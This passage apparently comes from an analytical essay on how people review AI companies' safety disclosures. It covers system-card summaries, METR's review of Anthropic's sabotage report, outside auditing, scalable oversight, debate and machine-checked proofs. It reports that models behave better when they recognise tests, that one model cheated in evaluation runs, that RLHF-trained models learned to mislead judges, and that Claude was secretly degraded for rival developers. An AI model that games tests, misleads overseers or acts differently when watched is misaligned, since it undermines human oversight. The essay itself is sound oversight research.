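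Three of STREAM's creators then used it to assess system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met, fully or in part, by at least one card. No card met the other seven, which included giving a sample question and stating what evidence would overturn the conclusion. The companies published all three cards before STREAM existed, so these results show that a standard could be useful but are not evidence that anyone has adopted it.

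Two of their examples show how much a summary can depend on one comparison. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, it turned out that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. (On one test the experts had answered a harder version, which flatters the model.)

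In OpenAI's report on its o3 model, o3 scored 59% on a multiple-choice version of a virology test, the same as the older o1. The test's creators recommend a harder version, which they published after OpenAI's report. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. If OpenAI had summarized its results as "no improvement in virology", the summary would have been accurate about those results but would still have misled readers.

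Neither project has shown that its format leads to better decisions. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a similar short format under a confusingly similar name, has not shown this either. It recommends that usability studies with the intended readers guide future versions.

### Who chooses what goes in the summary?

The main objection to layered disclosure is that whoever writes the summary decides what most readers will know. This went wrong in a small way in Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The version published on June 9, 2026 described the alignment risk as "low" in the executive summary but "very low" in section 2.4. Anthropic corrected the summary on June 25 and recorded the change in the changelog at the front of the card.

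The mistake was minor, and Anthropic had no obvious motive for it, since it made the model look riskier than the company believed it was. But for 16 days, anyone who read only the summary got the wrong rating. To notice the error, they would have had to compare page 3 with page 52, and the summary gives no section or page numbers for its claims.

Even after the correction, the summary has a more serious flaw. It omits the rest of section 2.4's verdict, that the risk is "higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". A reader who sees only "very low" would not know that the company considers its recent models riskier than its older ones.

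The summary is also too brief about METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. It fairly describes METR's testing as "consistent with" Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5 remains well below the level of the company's engineers, but METR called its evaluation preliminary. In the excerpt that Anthropic prints on pages 50 and 51, METR explains that it could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities with its tasks, and that a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

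A changelog helps with errors, because the company can correct a false statement once somebody notices it. It does little about omissions like these, since every sentence in the summary can still be accurate.

Without a summary, readers would still have to choose a few pages out of hundreds, with less to guide them. A fixed template is more promising than removing the summary, because it makes gaps easy to see. In the example that Dhar and colleagues give for the model Qwen3-4B-Base, the sections for safety tests and outside risk assessments contain only "N.A." By contrast, Park and colleagues found that people often fail to notice when ordinary prose leaves out an important step.

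A summary template covers only the questions its designers thought of. Anthropic's policy of secretly making Claude worse at helping rival developers was new, and a standard form from the year before would probably have had no row for it. A summary also needs a space for anything unusual, but the developer then has to judge what belongs there. An outside specialist could write that part instead, or an AI system could draft it, though either may introduce mistakes.

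### Three layers for one system card

A middle layer between the Fable 5 card's summary and its full text would help readers who have half an hour, which is longer than the summary takes but far too short for the full card. The table shows how three layers could work for one of Anthropic's conclusions, that Mythos 5 cannot yet automate AI research. The reading times are based on 119 words a minute, half the average speed, because the text is technical.

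| Layer | Reader | Length | Reading time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front page | Journalist or customer | 400 words | 3 minutes | Is there anything to look into? |
| Guide to the evidence | Official without specialist training | 10 pages | 24 minutes | Accept the conclusion, question the developer or call in a specialist? |
| Section 2.3 of the card | Specialist in AI research | 17 pages | 41 minutes | Does the evidence support the conclusion? |

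Reading all three would take 68 minutes, compared with 12.6 hours for the whole card at the same speed. A specialist would need longer to check any of the tests.

The front page could read: "We believe Mythos 5 cannot yet replace our researchers. We rely mainly on our staff's experience, because the model now passes nearly all our automated research tests." The second sentence shows readers what kind of evidence they are trusting, which Anthropic's actual summary does not.

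In the middle layer, a table like the one in STREAM's template would connect the claim to its evidence.

| Evidence | How far it supports the claim | Pages in the card |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's use of the model | Main support, but a matter of judgment | 37–42, 51 |
| Progress compared with earlier models | Needs explaining | 45–46 |
| Automated research tests | No longer supports it, since the model passes all but one | 47–48 |
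| METR's tests | Some support, but no upper limit on the model's abilities | 50–51 |

The second row needs explaining because two statements in the card seem to conflict. In the executive summary, Anthropic places the model's capabilities "on the expected trendline of improvement". But under a chart on page 46, it says that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 depart from the trend line on which Opus 4.7 and 4.8 sit. Both can be true if Anthropic now expects the faster progress that began with Mythos Preview. An official should still ask about this, because being "on trend" is less reassuring if the trend has recently become steeper. A page number beside the claim would help the official find the chart quickly.

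Readers can't find what a summary leaves out by following its links to the evidence. To find omissions, someone other than the summary's author has to start from the full card, list the findings a decision-maker ought to know, and look for them in the summary. The check doesn't have to cover every finding. If a summary leaves out 30% of these findings, checking ten at random has a 97% chance of exposing at least one omission.

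## When can specialists read on everyone else's behalf?

Checking a summary for omissions takes hours of reading and enough knowledge to see which findings matter. Most readers lack both the time and the knowledge, and the card omits some evidence that the developer keeps confidential. An expert intermediary with fuller access than the public can help with both problems by spending days or weeks on the material and publishing a judgment that others can read in minutes.

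In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publishing more cannot replace this arrangement, because developers have legitimate reasons to keep many safety details secret and readers need expertise to interpret them. Some contributors work for organizations that examine AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for this work, but the paper's point about secrecy is hard to dispute.

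Readers who accept a specialist's verdict save a lot of time, but they usually can't check it. They have to trust that the specialist saw the right evidence, had time to examine it, knew what a problem would look like and was free to report one. The specialist also has to say what the review could not establish, or readers will trust it too much.

### METR's review of a sabotage report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes METR's working conditions in unusual detail. Anthropic had written a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, meaning "autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes", such as poisoning the training data of its successors. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

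On February 11, 2026, Anthropic gave a small team at METR an unredacted draft of its report. METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent back a first review after 14 days. Anthropic revised the report by March 3, and METR finished an updated review the next day, 21 days after it started. METR (2026) published both versions on March 12.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. It assessed 15 claims and agreed or mostly agreed with 14. It was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. However, METR found significant problems in the reasoning behind seven of the 15 claims. Someone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss these problems, although the review's executive summary, which takes two or three minutes to read, does mention weak subclaims.

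One of METR's two main objections was that a model may recognize an artificial test and behave better than usual. METR also knew of minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed. While measuring the abilities of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, though it had not checked both models in the same way.

The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR pointed out that, according to the system card, five of the 16 had at first said this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

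Anyone could have found the problem with the survey by comparing two public documents, but other findings required access to private information. Anthropic told METR privately that its tests of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This slightly reassured METR about the model but made it slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

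The right to ask questions seems to have been more useful to METR than the right to see redacted text. Anthropic's answers led METR to drop or downgrade several objections. After Anthropic revised the report, METR removed another two significant issues and six minor ones. By contrast, METR says the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions.

Anthropic justified four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property and the fifth as protecting public safety. METR found these reasons broadly fair, though it would have described two of the passages differently and thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. Readers of the public version can't confirm any of this, but they have an outsider's word that the redactions don't hide anything decisive.

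METR was less independent than it wanted to be. A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic redact sensitive information from the review and veto its publication. In the end, METR rephrased one minor point. Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never appeared. Still, a reviewer who knows the company can block publication may soften a criticism without being asked. METR wants future agreements to let the company make redactions but not block publication.

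The review also came too late to affect the release. METR says it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers who must decide before a release don't have that evidence.

### How long outside testers get

At the end of 2025, outside testers rarely had more than a few weeks with a model, and often only days, according to Brundage and colleagues. By comparison, certification in aviation and nuclear power takes months. The testers also lost some of their time to software faults, strict limits on how fast they could query the model, and updates that made earlier results obsolete.

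Time was also short in the 2026 examples. SecureBio had the updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra for only seven days before its final report, and METR wanted more time with Claude Mythos 5.

| Examination | Time | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Typical outside test, 2025 | Days to a few weeks | Before release |
| METR on Anthropic's sabotage report, 2026 | 14 days to first review, 21 to final | After release |
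| SecureBio on GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | 4 days to preliminary findings, 18 to final report | Before release |

METR mostly judged arguments and evidence that Anthropic had already assembled, while SecureBio had to produce its own evidence. So METR's 21 days were not necessarily more generous than SecureBio's 18.

Reviewers with more time may finish after the developer has moved on to a newer model. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic released it on October 28, 2025, about five months after the Opus 4 card, together with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed little risk of automating AI research. By then, Anthropic had published the card for the newer Claude Mythos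 Preview.

Government institutes have sometimes had deeper access than private testers, including to models' written reasoning. Brundage and colleagues single out the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But governments publish little about these tests, so outsiders usually can't tell how many days an institute had with a model.

The US government expanded its testing in May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order of June 2 then created a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, according to the trade site PPC Land. The framework reportedly provides for testing up to 30 days before a model comes out, which would be longer than many private testers get. Fortune (2026) reported in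 August that the White House had decided not to publish the framework, a choice that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called "baffling". While the framework is unpublished, it is hard to judge what a government review is worth.

### Proposals for fuller audits

Brundage and colleagues want outside reviews to become more like financial audits. An auditor would use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims, and examine the company as a whole. An auditor who looked only at a public chatbot might correctly find it well controlled but miss a riskier model that the company uses only internally.

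They propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit can tell them.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor gets | Ready for use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model and some confidential information | Yes |
| 2 | Months at least | Internal safety documents, samples of training logs, interviews across the company | Expected in early to mid-2026 |
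| 3 | Several years | Full access to the models and authority to examine any concern | No |
| 4 | Continuous | Enough to detect active attempts at deception | No |

The paper recommends level 1 audits for all developers of the most advanced AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It counts METR's 2025 review among the first level 1 audits. Audits at these two levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch a company that is lying. This is a serious limit because fraud is among the things people most expect auditors to find.

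Each audit report would state its scope, its level of assurance and anything it left out. The company could publish a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. That check would have been useful for the Fable 5 card, whose executive summary did not mention that Anthropic considered its recent models riskier than older ones. Findings would expire when the model or its safeguards changed enough to undermine them, though there is no agreement on how much change is enough.

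Six companies have now promised to use outside auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, the two-page document calls for four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
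2. an internal team that checks those controls
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others

The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. In December the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

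The deadlines are in an odd order. The companies have until January 31, 2027 to adopt minimum standards for their controls, a month after they hire the people who will assess those controls. An auditor who signs a contract in December may not know which standards they will be assessing the company against.

None of the commitments Stan lists covers how companies choose and pay their auditors, what the auditors can see, or whether the public will learn what they find. If the auditors report only to the board, they may make the companies safer, but journalists and customers will still have to do the reading themselves. By the standard of METR's review, the accord so far establishes that auditors will examine the companies, but not whether anyone else can use their findings.

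### Are there enough auditors?

Brundage and colleagues estimate that organizations specializing in testing the most advanced AI for safety probably employed only a few hundred people full time in January 2026. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, and CAISI had far fewer. These numbers have probably grown since.

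That may be enough for the accord's six companies. If a level 2 audit takes ten specialists six months, six audits a year would require the equivalent of 30 full-time specialists, a tenth of a workforce of 300. Brundage and colleagues likewise think the field could cover many developers at the lower levels, but not every developer at the highest level.

But total headcount doesn't show shortages of particular skills. An expert in biological weapons can't stand in for an expert in deceptive models, and companies can't simply hire the UK government's staff. The six companies also have the same hiring deadline. If they all want their audits done early in 2027, AI auditors could have a busy season like the one that strains financial auditors.

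Requiring auditors to be independent shrinks the pool further because many experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit but let other team members hold them if they disclosed it. They also suggest training academic researchers and combining small specialist groups with large accounting or law firms, with one lead auditor responsible for the result.

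Another common safeguard, limiting the share of an auditor's fees that comes from any one client, is hard to apply in such a small industry. Financial auditors typically treat their independence as threatened if that share exceeds 10% or 15%. An auditor that worked only for the six signatories and charged each the same would get about 17% of its fees from each. To stay below either limit, it would need other clients or another source of money.

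### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

The best experiment on auditors' independence studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator for two years. Highly polluting factories had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

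The system already had strict rules on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. Regulators could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet factories could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements.

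The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly selected half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
- Independent technicians made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

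Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, or 23 percentage points. Factories under the new system also polluted less afterward, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts.

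Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This suggests that even reputable auditors' independence can depend on the terms of their contract.

The repeat visits probably had more influence than you would expect from a 20% rate. If each reading has a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who invents ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked. But Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. They found some nonrandomized evidence that paying for accuracy in the second year helped on its own.

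AI companies' arrangements with their auditors look more like Gujarat's old system. Companies decide whom to invite, and under the accord they hire their own auditors. They also control access to future models, which an evaluator may need to keep working. In a system closer to Gujarat's new one, companies would pay into a shared fund, and an independent body would choose the auditors and have a second team repeat some of their tests.

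Brundage and colleagues discuss several ways to pay auditors, including industry levies, funds run by regulators, and payment by insurers. They don't recommend one because there is little evidence on which works best, but they want progress by the end of 2026, which is also the deadline for the six companies to hire auditors themselves.

The comparison with Gujarat is weak in several ways. A technician can check a chimney reading by measuring again, but nobody can measure whether the risk of sabotage is "very low". Repeat checks would work for parts of an AI audit, since a second team could rerun a test or check a quotation. For the overall judgment, the nearest equivalent is to give two teams the same evidence and see whether they agree.

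Gujarat also had many auditors who could do roughly the same job. Random assignment makes less sense when only a few groups know how to test for a particular danger, though an independent body could still choose among them. The accord also creates no power like that of Gujarat's regulator, which could fine or close a factory. That power is presumably why truthful reports led to less pollution.

There is no evidence that AI evaluators fabricate results as Gujarat's auditors did. Charities fund part of the evaluators' work, and METR published a lot of criticism of a company whose cooperation it needs. The more likely danger is that evaluators soften their wording or fail to pursue a question, and the Gujarat experiment did not measure either.

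### Unofficial readers

Bloggers and academics who analyze system cards don't face these conflicts because they have no special access to lose. Zvi Mowshowitz and the researchers at Simula could choose what to examine in the Fable 5 card and publish without the developer's permission. They also work fast enough to influence developers, as Anthropic's quick reversal of its policy on rival models showed.

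But unofficial readers can judge only what the company discloses. An attentive blogger could have noticed that five employees changed their answers about Opus 4.6, but could not have learned about the flawed sabotage tests until METR or Anthropic mentioned them. Unofficial readers also have no duty to cover anything, or to say when they haven't. If one falls ill or loses interest, a card may go without a close public reading.

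When everyone relies on one reader, they also share that reader's mistakes. If a thousand people depend on someone with a 30% chance of noticing a particular fault, there is a 70% chance that all of them miss it. Three independent readers would cut that chance to 34%. Actual readers would do less well, because people who write about AI safety read one another and tend to look for the same problems.

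Readers could reduce this overlap by starting with different chapters. They could also spend a few minutes listing the sections they skipped or skimmed, so that others can see which parts nobody has read closely.

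## Can AI assistance or machine-checked proof save reviewers' time?

An AI system can go through a 300-page report in minutes, so it could help the people who oversee AI. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for helping people judge work that they don't have the time or skill to check alone. But the assistant can be wrong too, and an overseer who needs help with the work may not notice.

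### Answering with an unreliable assistant

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people five minutes to answer each multiple-choice question about a story of around 5,000 words, enough time to read about a quarter of it at average speed. Participants could also question a chatbot that had the full text but often made mistakes. Another group answered specialized exam questions without a time limit.

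| Who answered | Timed reading | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 49% | 57% |
| Chatbot alone, asked directly | 59% | 57% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 67% | 66% |
| People with the chatbot | 77% | 75% |
| Skilled people, published estimates | 94% | 90% |

These results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues dropped a fifth person from each group for doing too well without the chatbot. Seeing the correct answer after each question also helped participants learn when to trust the chatbot, but overseers rarely get such feedback.

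In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot about an exam question were less likely to get it right. They suggest that participants mostly answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest.

A rough calculation supports this. With four options per question, people who know 43% of the answers and guess the rest would score about 57%. If participants had replaced every guess with the chatbot's answer, which was right 57% of the time, they would have scored about 76%, almost exactly their actual score. The same calculation predicts 72% for the reading questions, a little below the actual 77%. Some participants in that group asked the chatbot for quotations and looked them up in the story, so they may have done some real checking. Accepting answers you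 can't judge works only while you know things the AI doesn't, and there are fewer such things with newer models.

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments. In one, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-4, knowing it was usually but not always right. Half first read its arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall. In the other experiment, people researched GPT-4's answers online, some with its guidance on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. This looks like confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Extra research time may do little for an overseer who already expects the AI to be right.

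### Models that learn to look right

Training can also make an AI's mistakes harder to catch. Developers commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which rewards a model for answers that people approve of. People can't rate every answer, so developers usually use an automatic score in place of human ratings.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models this way in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Thirty-five readers then had three minutes to judge each of the models' answers about a long text, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often they approved incorrect answers and programs.

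| Task and automatic score used in training | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, predicted judgments of similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Reading, predicted general preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 30% | 48% |

The models' answers were barely more accurate after training. The students spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model (558 seconds on average, up from 540), so carelessness doesn't explain their extra mistakes. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests the students wrote.

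These judges had no part in the training, so the models had learned habits that also fooled new people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often. The experiment used models much weaker than today's, so the exact percentages are out of date, but the same incentive exists wherever a developer rewards an assistant for satisfying busy reviewers.

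### Assistance that points to the evidence

The best evidence that AI assistance can save time without lowering quality comes from debt collection cases. Attorneys at the Los Angeles Superior Court spend about four minutes per case checking about 55 pages of files against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that judges whether a case meets each requirement and highlights the passages it relied on.

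Sixty-six law students were randomly assigned to review cases with or without an AI assistant. The assistant cut the average time per requirement by 26%, from about 49 seconds to 37, and raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. The results for each requirement show that students working alone caught 67 of 89 defects (75%), while those with the assistant caught 75 (84%). Most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms.

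The savings were largest, at 30 to 34%, on requirements where students had to search many pages for particular facts. Confirming a highlighted date is much quicker than finding it. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some where students working alone got the answer right. The students were new to the task and had up to ten minutes per case, so the gains for experienced attorneys could be larger or smaller.

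Reviewers can also save time by checking only the items on which the AI is least confident. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI system check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. It judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Leaving just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing people the evidence the AI had found raised it to 91.3%.

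The 15% of sentences that people reviewed contained nearly half of the AI's mistakes. About 125 more were in sentences that the AI was confident about and no person reviewed. Only random checks would reveal how common those are. The classifier that replaced Claude Code's permission prompts leaves a similar gap, because users don't see the dangerous commands it wrongly allows.

What the assistant displays also affects how well people do. When Jain and colleagues showed people the AI's verdict and confidence, people relied on the AI too much. With practice, people improved so much that even seeing evidence from the assistant stopped helping, and assistance that steered them more strongly toward an answer made them do worse. An employer who tests an assistant on new staff could therefore overestimate how useful it will be to them a few months later.

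Speed can also trade off against resistance to errors. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people reporting illegal online content decided faster with conventional AI advice when that advice was correct. When the AI was wrong, they lost less accuracy with "evaluative" assistance, which helps people weigh the options instead of recommending one.

### Debate between AI systems

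In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that each system would expose the other's errors so the judge would not have to find them alone.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, worked out how little a judge might need to read. In the simplest version:

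1. System A carries out a long task and writes down every step.
2. System B examines all the steps and either accepts them or points to one that it says is wrong.
3. The human checks only that step, and A loses if it is wrong.

Suppose A reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. A has to predict what share of people would agree that the flaw is there, say three-quarters. If B objects, human raters consider just that question, so nobody has to read the other studies. A wins if the share who agree is close enough to its prediction, and otherwise B wins.

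The method is "doubly efficient" because the judge does very little work and the honest system doesn't need vastly more computing than the task itself. The human effort stays the same however long the task is. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits, or yes-or-no facts, a judge must look up when B challenges a calculation. For a calculation of s elementary steps, the number is at most log₂(s) + 3. That is about 23 bits for a million steps, 20 of which only identify the challenged step, and about 33 bits for a billion.

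But a fixed amount of work can still be enormous. When human judgments vary, the 2023 protocol has the judge sample many of them. Even if a small change in people's judgments changes the final answer by no more than the same amount, the published formula calls for about 20 million judgments on the disputed step. The formula serves a proof, and a practical version would presumably need far fewer. Still, when judgments vary, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a reviewer could judge a debate in an afternoon.

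The 2023 result also depends on several assumptions:

- A careful person with enough time could have checked the whole task step by step.
- The systems can accurately predict how people would judge each step.
- People's judgments are reliable enough to settle the dispute.
- The honest system can find the other's error.

The last assumption is especially doubtful outside the protocol's strict format. A dishonest system may be able to construct an argument with a flaw that an honest system would take impossibly long to find. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. If both systems are copies of one model, B may also overlook whatever A overlooked.

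Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, likewise doubt that two systems will be equally capable and that one of them will be truthful. They propose using one system and having a person check a sample of the human judgments that its work relies on. This works if the final answer would stay the same when a small share of those judgments were wrong. If 1% of them are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of the wrong ones. Checking a sample is not enough when a single wrong judgment could change the answer.

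Experiments with people have been modestly encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words, so a judge could read a debate in about two and a half minutes.

Judges chose the correct statement out of two 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in some cases and the wrong one in others, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Accuracy before the debate was low partly by design, because the researchers wanted about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic.

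A final score of 57.6% is still poor, since guessing would give 50%. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference between the final scores could easily be due to chance. The evidence that debate corrected people's mistakes is stronger than the evidence that it informed them better than a single adviser did. In the earlier *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 were also more accurate after a debate than after hearing from one adviser.

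Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI would save even more time, but the results were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

### AI as the reviewer

An AI review doesn't necessarily reduce the work of the person who makes the final decision. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied open-source maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts. They compared 689 maintainers who started using GitHub's Copilot reviewer with 1,902 who did not.

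After adopting Copilot's code review, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each. Contributors seem to have responded to the faster feedback by submitting more. Submissions from people jumped in the first month, then fell below those in the comparison group, but submissions from automated accounts kept rising. Most of these accounts were simple programs for routine tasks rather than AI agents. Among pull requests from people, those that Copilot had reviewed were merged slightly faster than those it hadn't, but among pull requests from automated accounts, the ones it had reviewed took longer.

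Xu and colleagues counted items rather than hours. Pull requests submitted by people also added about 14% fewer lines each, so maintainers may have had no more human-written code to read than before. Maintainers chose whether to use the tool, and some may have adopted it because they expected to be busier. Still, the result fits the survey in which developers who used AI for reviewing found it no easier to keep up.

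Some AI review comments are not worth the time it takes to read them. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests written by AI agents. Projects merged 45% of those that only AI had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. In most of the AI-reviewed pull requests that projects rejected or abandoned, fewer than a third of the comments mentioned a serious problem. But the researchers identified serious problems largely by keywords, and projects may assign human reviewers mainly to changes they already want. The lower merge rate could also mean that the AI rightly discouraged bad changes.

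AI does better in reviews of scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and supported by evidence, while the best human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues no human reviewer had mentioned.

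However, the scientists spent 469 hours rating those criticisms, or about 9.5 minutes on each. At that rate, an average AI review, with 4.2 criticisms, takes about 40 minutes to check. Checking is worthwhile if it reveals a serious flaw, but it takes time away from other work.

Adding more AI reviewers would also help less than adding more people. Two AI reviewers raised the same issues 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human and sometimes lost track of material spread across a long paper and its supplementary files. They could have similar difficulty with a system card that runs to hundreds of pages.

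Judging which safety research is worth doing seems to be harder for AI. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better of two AI safety proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance and an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, small differences between models mean little, but there is no sign that newer models are catching up with experts. An overseer would be unwise to let any of these models decide which safety proposals a person should read.

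### Proofs that software can check

An overseer doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote a machine-checked proof. A *proof checker* such as Lean is a program that verifies a proof written in a formal language, rejecting it if any step doesn't follow from the earlier ones. The overseer only needs to check that the statement proved, including the definitions it uses, is the one they wanted. That may take minutes even when the proof is thousands of lines long.

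Until recently, writing such proofs about software took too much work for most projects. Verifying the core of the seL4 operating system took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic gives the example of a library for RISC-V chips, where Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

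This is much stronger than passing a set of tests because it covers every input within the limit. But each part of the statement leaves something unchecked.

| What the proof covers | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Memory errors | The program gives a wrong answer without crashing |
| Test programs built from the library | A product uses the library in a way the test programs don't |
| Programs with a single thread | Parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other |
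| Inputs up to a set size | A larger input causes a crash |

In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, one program ignored refunds when adding up members' charges. A valid proof that the program never crashes would not have revealed this defect. To prove that the program handles refunds correctly, someone first has to state what it should do with them. An AI can draft that statement, but a person has to examine the draft to avoid rubber-stamping it.

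Claude also had to fix bugs in some of the libraries before it could complete the proofs. Those proofs apply only to the repaired code, so an overseer has to confirm that the repaired version is the one in use.

Even experts can formally verify a different statement from the one they published. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked one of their main debate theorems in Lean, but the protocol they verified differs in some details from the one in the paper. They advise readers who are unsure to trust the numbers in the Lean version. The Lean proof shows that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but it can't show that real AI systems predict human judgments as well as the theorem requires.

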